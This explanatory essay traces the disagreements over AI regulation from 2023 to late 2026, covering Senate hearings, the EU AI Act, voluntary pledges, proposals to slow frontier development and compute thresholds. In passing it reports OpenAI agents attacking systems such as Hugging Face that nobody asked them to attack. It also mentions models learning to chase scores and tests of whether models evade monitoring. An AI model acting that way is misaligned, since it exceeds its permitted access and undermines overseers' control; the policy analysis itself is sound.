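# Why AI companies and lawmakers did not agree on rules for AI in 2023, and where the disagreement stands

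## The calls for AI rules in 2023 and what came of them

In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies told the United States Congress that their technology needed regulation, and most of the lawmakers who spoke about it agreed. In September, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that the big companies supported regulation but did not necessarily agree on what that meant, and that members of Congress wanted legislation but had little consensus on what to put in it. Congress passed no general AI law that year. By early December 2026 it had still not passed a law on the most capable models, although the European Union and several US states had.

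### Frontier models, ChatGPT and GPT-4

Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write computer code or answer a medical question. The policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defines frontier models more narrowly, as highly capable models that could plausibly have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. It acknowledges that this definition is not yet precise enough for a binding law. Part of the difficulty is that the models that need regulating change over time. Better defences can make a once dangerous model tolerable, while more efficient training methods let developers reach the same dangerous abilities with less computing. Most legislators have still written laws and bills that apply above a compute threshold, which is a number of training operations such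 as 10^26.

Two OpenAI products brought such models to legislators' attention. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that answers questions in convincingly human prose. The first worries came from teachers and were about homework. By the following spring, people also feared that the new tools would mislead the public, spread falsehoods, violate copyright and eliminate jobs, according to O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more powerful model. A group of researchers and executives, including Elon Musk, responded with an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training anything stronger for at least six months. The letter had nearly 34,000 signatures by December, according to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

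### The companies and the legislators

The companies that came to Washington were not all in the same business. OpenAI sold access to its own models. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built its technology into Microsoft products, including the search engine Bing. Google earned most of its money from advertising and had a rival chatbot called Bard. Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI employees, sold access to a model called Claude. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also earned most of its money from advertising. It gave away its Llama models as open-weight models, which meant anyone could download, run and alter the trained parameters. IBM sold AI software and consulting to other businesses. Nvidia sold the chips that most of the others used to train their models.

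The debate also involved younger companies such as Inflection, Cohere and Stability AI, and the venture capital firms that fund start-ups. One of those firms, Andreessen Horowitz, sent a partner to the Senate's discussions. Investors had a stake in the details because a rule that a company the size of Microsoft could comply with might keep a start-up out of the market.

Two groups in the Senate took up AI rules separately. One was the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, under its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri. The other was led by Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, and included the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

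The White House could get promises from companies and give orders to federal agencies, but only Congress could pass a law. In the European Union, the Commission drafts laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on a text. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, so Europe entered 2023 with a bill under consideration.

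### April to December 2023

On April 13, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published a request for comment in the Federal Register (2023). The agency asked which measures could give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical and safe. It had in mind something like financial audits, which let investors trust a company's accounts. NTIA (2023) announced that it had received about 1,447 comments by the June deadline. In May, the White House also called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

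The Senate hearing took place on May 16, and Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published the proceedings the same day. Blumenthal opened by playing a clone of his voice, made with software trained on his speeches. It read remarks that ChatGPT had written when he asked how he would begin. He then told the witnesses that Congress had once faced the same choice over social media and had failed to act. Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out to be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

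Three witnesses testified. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked for "precision regulation", IBM's term for regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk rather than regulating the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had joined the call for a pause, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before release, in a process similar to clinical trials for drugs. In the long run, he also wanted an international research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The tone was friendly, and Blumenthal hoped the rest of the industry would follow the example of OpenAI and IBM. But Altman and Montgomery had asked for quite different laws, because licensing powerful models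 would regulate the technology itself, which IBM was urging Congress not to do.

In June, Schumer set out his policy objectives, called the SAFE Innovation Framework, and said that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a subject this large. On July 21, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and labelling. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, includes the text as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reports that eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined on September 12.

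Blumenthal and Hawley meanwhile continued to hold hearings. They heard from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and announced a framework for legislation on September 8, according to Inside Privacy (2023). Four days later they held another hearing with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Nvidia's chief scientist. In his opening statement, Blumenthal said that regulation was certain and that only its timing and content were undecided (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). He hoped to have legislation by the end of the year.

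On September 13 Schumer's group held the first of nine private "AI Insight Forums". Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Arvind Krishna of IBM attended, and everyone in the room raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should have a role. Schumer said afterwards, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, that more than 60 senators attended. Hawley, who had co-written the Senate's fullest proposal, refused to go to this, its largest discussion of the subject, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

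The forums went on until December 6 and covered copyright, work, privacy, national security and what Schumer called doomsday scenarios. Miller counted 127 attendees at the first seven, thirteen of them from labor unions. The series ended without a bill. Rounds told reporters that it was now up to the committees to say what interested them.

On October 30, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) without waiting for Congress. It gave federal agencies a long list of tasks and required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. An executive order can use only powers the president already has, and a later president can cancel it.

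Europe got furthest. The Parliament adopted its amendments to the AI Act on June 14, and final talks with the Council began on December 6, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models. Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled that point within the first 22 hours, apparently on the Parliament's terms. By December 8 they had a provisional deal on the whole act. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the deal included safeguards for general-purpose models and fines of 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the gravest violations. The act became law in 2024.

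### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The framework was the fullest proposal from American legislators that year, though it was an outline, not a bill. Its full text, in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), is five paragraphs long, one for each part.

1. The first part is a licensing regime. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models, with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence they would have to maintain programs for risk management, data governance, incident reporting and pre-deployment testing, which means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. The body could audit applicants. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators worried about regulatory capture, the shaping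 of rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

2. The second part is legal accountability. Both the oversight body and the victims themselves could take a company to court when its models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm that the law recognizes. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. It would also directly prohibit some harms, such as sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, AI-generated child abuse material and election interference.

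3. For national security, the senators proposed export controls, sanctions and other legal limits on the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations.

4. On transparency, developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and of serious incidents.

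5. The last part concerns consumers and children. A company using AI in high-risk decisions would have to give notice of it and offer a human review. People would control how AI systems use their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

The first part combined two ideas that had diverged at the May hearing. It would cover some companies because of how capable their models are and others because of what their models do. The senators did not define "sophisticated" or set a compute threshold. They also did not choose between negligence, under which a developer pays for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, and strict liability, under which it pays however careful it was. They suggested letting state attorneys general help with enforcement, but did not say whether the federal law would override, or preempt, state AI laws, an issue that later became one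 of the main obstacles in Congress. A bill needs such choices, but a short outline can omit them, and its brevity probably made it easier for a Democrat and a conservative Republican to sign it.

### What became law

By the end of 2023, Congress had passed neither a statute based on the framework nor any other general AI law. Since then it has legislated only on narrow AI issues. In December 2025, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. Congress also put provisions on military and intelligence uses of AI into the annual defense act, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Neither law sets requirements that the developer of a frontier model must meet before release.

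President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His June 2026 order on advanced models set up voluntary oversight but did not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2026 the heads of the major companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, as the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported.

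Some states went further. California and New York enacted laws on frontier models in 2025, and Illinois approved one in 2026. All three require developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and will address severe risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones, close to what the companies already did, became law.

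Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In early December, three serious proposals on frontier AI were before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The proposals differ on whether a company needs approval before every release, a question close to the one Altman and Montgomery disagreed on in May 2023. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that their senators chose Schumer as leader again on December 1.

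The disputes that began in 2023 are mainly about a few questions. Should the rules cover powerful models, risky uses or both, and should they bind small developers and open-weight models as well as large companies? Should a company need permission to build or release a model, and from whom? Who should pay when AI causes harm, and should it matter how careful the developer was? Should companies test their own models, or should someone independent do it? What should developers have to disclose to the government and to the public?

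## Agreement in principle, on a pledge and on a rule

People who say they agree about regulating AI may mean only that the government should do something. Or they may mean that companies should promise to follow certain practices, or that a particular rule should legally bind companies. Unlike a promise, a rule needs a definition of whom it covers, a list of duties, an enforcer and a penalty.

Almost anyone can agree that the government should make sure somebody tests powerful models for safety. Companies agree on a pledge when each promises to test its own models before release. To agree on a rule, they might have to accept that any developer who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must test whether the model can help with biological weapons, send the results to the Commerce Department, wait for an answer, and pay a set fine for skipping any of these steps. A company that supported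 testing in general and had made the pledge could still object to the threshold, the department, the wait or the fine.

A company can favour government action without promising anything, and it can promise to test its models while lobbying against a law that would require it to. A rule can also exist without general agreement. The European Union passed its AI Act although France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct for general-purpose models, and the act binds companies that never signed a pledge. To pass a law, a legislature needs a majority for one text, which is less than unanimity but much harder to get than a show of hands in favour of government action.

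### The show of hands in September 2023

Schumer's question at the first Insight Forum was so broad that guests could raise their hands with a licensing agency, a label on election advertisements or a research budget in mind. Money was one of the easier subjects. Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested spending $32 billion on beneficial uses of AI, and Schumer listed government help for such work among the points of consensus. He told reporters that there had been various suggestions on licensing and testing but no consensus.

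The format made it easy to stop at agreement in principle, because nobody had to say which version of the other side's proposal they would accept. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) report in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* that each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice. One person in the room told them that Musk and Schmidt had talked about risks to human existence, that Zuckerberg had brought up open-weight models, and that Krishna of IBM had opposed the licensing that other companies favoured. The same person noticed broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems. This is one anonymous account of a closed meeting, but it fits what the companies were saying in public. Miller adds that the senators could not ask questions, and that the sharpest tension was over how to act. Some guests wanted a new agency, while others wanted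 to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards.

Musk did not think this was a problem. He told reporters that rule-making starts with a group trying to understand the situation, followed by a proposed rule, objections from industry and eventually a sort of consensus. He compared AI rules to seat belts, which carmakers had opposed for a very long time despite clear evidence that they saved lives. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't favour waiting for consensus, because the US government required seat belts in new cars from 1968 without first getting every carmaker to agree.

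Schumer gave a reason why pledges would not be enough. In remarks that Senate Democrats published, he said that many of the companies in the room had already made promises to the White House, but that "rogue companies" would not go along and would drag everybody down to the lowest common denominator. A careful company that spends months on testing loses customers to a careless one that doesn't. This is a reason to have some rule, but it supports a licensing agency, a testing law and strict liability about equally well, so it gave senators no basis for choosing among them.

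IBM's example shows how little a pledge settles about regulation. When IBM joined the White House commitments, it promised, among other things, to test its models before release. The next day, its chief executive argued against licensing. These positions were consistent because IBM had never promised to seek anyone's permission.

### The executives' call for a slowdown in 2026

Three years later, a smaller group backed a proposal that sounded much more specific. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman wrote that he agreed, and Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (*Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO*, NDTV, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who chairs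 Google DeepMind, posted that the direction was correct but that the "details need working through" (*Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, The Business Times).

Amodei had thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Two things changed his mind, he explained in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. He proposed three steps:

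1. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

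Altman, too, promised to admit evaluators. Otherwise, the executives had agreed only on a general aim, and each already had a different idea of how to pursue it. Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Hassabis linked Amodei's essay to his own plan for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release, while Musk reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models. Either a standards body or a panel of rivals would examine a model before its public release, but a company might trust only one of them with its secrets.

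The companies also disagreed about bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Two days after Amodei's essay, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they feared the result would let the industry police itself.

On November 30, both companies published more detailed plans, within hours of each other. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law and named five principles for it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarized what they would require. Developers would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it found the model unsafe. Evaluators would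 work inside the companies. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build the next. It would give people time to find a model's flaws before the model is used to build its successor.

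In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, instead proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To go past each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals matched people's, might be beyond human control if it was far enough beyond human understanding. They thought the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

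Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identified the main difference between the plans, which is that Amodei's leaves decisions to the law and OpenAI's leaves them to agreement among the labs. OpenAI gave governments no specific role, and did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that crossed it. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing regime in 2023, so OpenAI's plan was a step back from a rule, at least on paper. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced a post in which he called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

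### The dispute over perplexity

Companies that agree to limit something also have to agree on how to measure it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. To measure perplexity, a developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each actual next token. The average of −log *p* over all the tokens is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average, so better predictors have lower perplexity. A model that always gave equal chances to ten tokens, one of them the right one, would have a perplexity of 10.

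Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that ordinary benchmarks stop being informative as models master them, but prediction has remained informative through every generation. On OpenAI's test text, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has now dropped below 0.8, where Pachocki sees transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so whoever sets the next limit will have to choose a number without knowing which abilities it excludes.

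Pachocki wanted developers to stop at such a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a "concrete milestone". *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) noted, citing Reuters, that he did not say what the milestone was, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures in return, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then train the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. This can make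 the model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* takes figures from Kaplan's article that compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
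| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expected developers to game the measure once something depended on it. A cap on pretraining alone might make models less safe, because it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He preferred to combine benchmarks taken after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, evaluators inside the companies, and a delay before companies use a new model to help build the next one.

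Kaplan's objection is strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but OpenAI had not asked for quite that much. OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to each other than Altman and IBM had been in 2023. Both wanted developers to prove their safeguards before going further, and Amodei had called OpenAI's figures a step towards a common measure. Each had also slowed down on its own. OpenAI said that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. They had not agreed on what quantity a rule should limit, which body should check compliance, or whether the rule should be backed by law. Some legislators wanted to stop AI rather than slow it down. Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei's essay by writing that "Laws are better" than blog posts, and he has a bill with Senator Bernie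 Sanders to ban superintelligent AI.

### The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

Companies found pledges much easier to agree on. The document that seven of them accepted in July 2023 contains eight commitments. The companies promised to

- test models internally and externally for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking and self-replication;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
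- protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters, from theft;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop ways for people to recognize AI-made sound and images;
- publish their models' abilities and limitations;
- give priority to research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The text has a kind of coverage clause, because its promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful than the best models of mid-2023, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. It also sets duties, though a court could not easily apply the one to "give priority to research". It names no enforcer and no penalty.

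*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score the public disclosures of sixteen companies, the original fifteen and Apple, which joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero in that area.

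A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and a rubric based on public disclosure gives no credit for security measures they haven't described. Some signers, such as Palantir, mostly build products on other companies' models, so promises written for frontier developers fit them badly. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise if they can't tell whether it was kept. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

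The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, goes some way towards meeting this criticism. Trump had dismissed the executives' calls for regulation two weeks before, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported, and he described the Accord as corporate "self-policing". Companies and a president can evidently agree on a pledge without agreeing that government should regulate. The document is a single page. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises four layers of control:

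1. Internal controls monitor models in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and fixes them when they don't.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

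In 2023 the companies promised a long list of good practices but almost no way of checking them. The Accord covers fewer subjects, is mostly about checking, and includes dates. On December 3, 2026, the administration's AI task force met the signers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). CNA (2026) reported that the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

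On this timetable, the auditors will have their contracts a month before the standards are due. The standards are internal, and the company hires the auditor, who reports to the company's board. No public authority can refuse a model because of a bad audit. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* called such self-regulation "tantamount today to no regulation". That seems too harsh on a promise with deadlines, since journalists and investors can see in February whether a company has missed them, though they will find it much harder to see whether the controls are any good.

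The signers also said they would meet regularly to set standards. Such a pledge may need legal protection to work, because rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Crowell & Moring noted that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on pacing.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

The debate came closest to unanimity in a survey of experts. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote to 92 leading experts at AI labs, universities and civil society organizations, and 51 (55%) replied. The respondents rated 50 statements about what labs should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. On average, they agreed with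 all 50. For each of several practices, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, having third parties audit models, restricting unsafe uses, and red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

The statements were about what labs should do, so agreement with them does not show that experts had settled what the law should require and that only politics stood in the way. An expert who thinks that labs should hire outside auditors might want a statute that requires audits, a licence that depends on the results, or a few years of voluntary experiments because audits are too immature to write into law. The survey may also overstate agreement, because the researchers chose whom to ask and the 41 people who did not answer may have been less keen on the whole subject.

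The statements were also easy to accept because nobody had to weigh one against another. A law on audits has to specify how much access the auditor gets, which developers are too small to bear the expense, and whether a company that passes an audit gains any protection in court. People who agreed that audits are good disagreed about every one of these details.

### Pledges as a first draft of law

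Defenders of pledges can answer that they are a starting point for law. The companies openly meant the 2023 commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Amodei similarly argued in September 2026 that companies should set standards together while legislators work, because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing quickly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted the passage.

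The record supports this argument. In July 2023 the companies promised to test their models, and in October Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their test results. Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and two years later California and New York made such frameworks compulsory. Crowell & Moring found many of the Accord's principles, including internal risk management and independent evaluation, in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. When a law copies an existing practice, legislators know that the practice is possible, and companies that already follow it have less reason to object.

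But a first draft of this kind covers only the duties. CSIS found that modest proposals passed in the states and the most demanding failed, which is what one would expect if lawmakers could easily borrow the agreed part and had to fight for the rest. The Accord's signers conceded only that it might make sense "over time" to turn their promises into law. The three main proposals before Congress in December 2026 would let a regulator block a dangerous model, and neither White House pledge has a clause on that power for lawmakers to copy.

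## Which models, uses and developers the rules should cover

A legislature can regulate uses of AI or the models themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates uses. A company that wants to sell software for reading X-rays must tell the agency what the software is for and show that it does the job safely. A law on hiring tools could work the same way, and would apply whether the software ran on GPT-4 or a spreadsheet formula. A rule on models applies earlier, when a developer has trained a system but nobody knows whether it will be used to read X-rays, screen job applicants, write speeches or break into computers.

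Who has to comply depends largely on whether the rules cover uses of AI or the models themselves. Rules on uses apply mainly to hospitals, banks, employers and the firms that sell software to them, while rules on models apply to the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model.

### IBM's precision regulation

Montgomery told the Senate in May 2023 that AI is just a tool. Her plan for regulating its uses, in the transcript that Hendrix published, had four parts:

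1. The strictest rules would apply to the uses that pose the greatest risks to people and society.
2. Lawmakers would say clearly which uses count as high-risk.
3. Consumers would know when they were dealing with an AI system and could ask for a person instead.
4. Companies would assess the effects of AI in high-risk uses, including how it performed on tests for bias, and attest that they had done so.

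Regulators can work with rules based on how AI is used. Whether GPT-4 is safe depends on what it is used for, but an employer can find out whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Such rules also cover small models, which matters because a bank that wrongly refuses someone a mortgage does the same damage whatever the size of its model. Some of the law already exists, since American lenders must give rejected applicants the reasons, whatever software the lender used.

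Altman wanted rules for models above a certain level of capability. One argument for this approach is that thousands of businesses build on the same few models. A fault the developer misses can turn up in all their products, so checking the model once takes less work than checking every product. Another argument is that some abilities, such as finding security flaws in other people's software, are dangerous in any product.

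IBM's approach assumes that the danger lies in how AI is used, which is true of mortgage lending but much less true of hacking. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 during one of OpenAI's own tests, not while they were working for a customer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier law, counts unauthorized access to outside databases among the harms that have gone from hypothetical to documented. Recursive self-improvement also happens inside a laboratory, before there is a product. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised House bill, the FRONTIER Act, now treats it as a category of catastrophic risk. IBM could propose that Congress add "AI research" to the list of high-risk uses, but this would in effect be a rule on models, because only a few companies do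 this research at the frontier.

A list of high-risk uses also works only if somebody can foresee the uses. Altman testified that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before its release. Marcus pointed out that OpenAI brought out plug-ins a month after the release, and that other developers soon built AutoGPT, which had direct access to the internet and could write source code. Tests of a chatbot would not have revealed much about a system like that. This is a problem for Altman's position as well as IBM's, because a developer that cannot foresee uses cannot test for them before release either. It can still test a model's abilities, such as whether the model can break into a server, without knowing who will use them.

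The last assumption is that users can correct a model's mistakes. Altman relied on it at the hearing when he said that users were fairly sophisticated and knew they had to check what a model told them, but he also worried that they would think less critically as models improved. His worry seems better founded than his reassurance, since someone who has seen a chatbot get ninety-nine answers right has little reason to check the hundredth. The person harmed may also be someone other than the user, with no chance to check the answer. Marcus told the senators that a chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist.

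An employer that builds a hiring tool on GPT-4 can test the tool for bias, but it can't see the training data, which Marcus complained was unknown outside OpenAI, and it can't retrain the model. If the rules cover only how AI is used, the employer is responsible for a fault that only OpenAI can fix.

So precision regulation, which sets rules for specific uses of AI, works well for lending and hiring but poorly for hacking or help with weapons. A legislature worried about both kinds of harm needs rules for models as well as uses. Blumenthal and Hawley reached that conclusion in a few lines of their framework, and the European Union took most of 2023 to reach it.

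### Europe's dispute over foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal closely resembled what IBM later asked Congress for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict duties for a list of high-risk uses that included hiring and credit scoring. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme well because OpenAI had not built it for any particular purpose. In June 2023 the Parliament therefore added duties for developers of foundation models, which are general models that other companies use to build products. Developers would have had to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, register their models and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

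Spain, which chaired the Council's meetings that autumn, proposed a tiered compromise in which the most powerful models would face extra duties. France, Germany and Italy then opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives left a November 10 negotiating session early in protest.

In a joint paper later that month, the three governments argued that the risks lay in the applications of AI and not in the technology, which is almost exactly IBM's argument. Under their proposal, developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU might add some later if developers kept breaking the codes. France and Germany also had promising young developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which hoped to catch up with American companies.

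The Parliament's negotiators would not accept codes of conduct alone. One argument for their position was that, without duties on the developer, a small European firm that built on an American model would be legally responsible for something it could not inspect. In the December deal, they won binding rules in two tiers.

- Every developer of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data.
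- Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

A developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the upper tier if it is capable enough or has enough users. The three governments failed to prevent binding rules, but most developers were spared the heavier duties, and companies can still use the codes to show that they comply. The act also kept its list of high-risk uses, so a European bank has obligations because of how it uses AI, and OpenAI has them because of the models it develops. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

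### Why laws count training operations

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. Training a language model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

operations. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European line and well below the American one.

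Legislators like the number of training operations as a measure for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training, when the model's abilities are still unknown. An inspector can check it against the chips and time used. It also spares small companies, because operations cost money. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months, if each chip managed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. For most of the past decade, models trained with more computing were also more capable.

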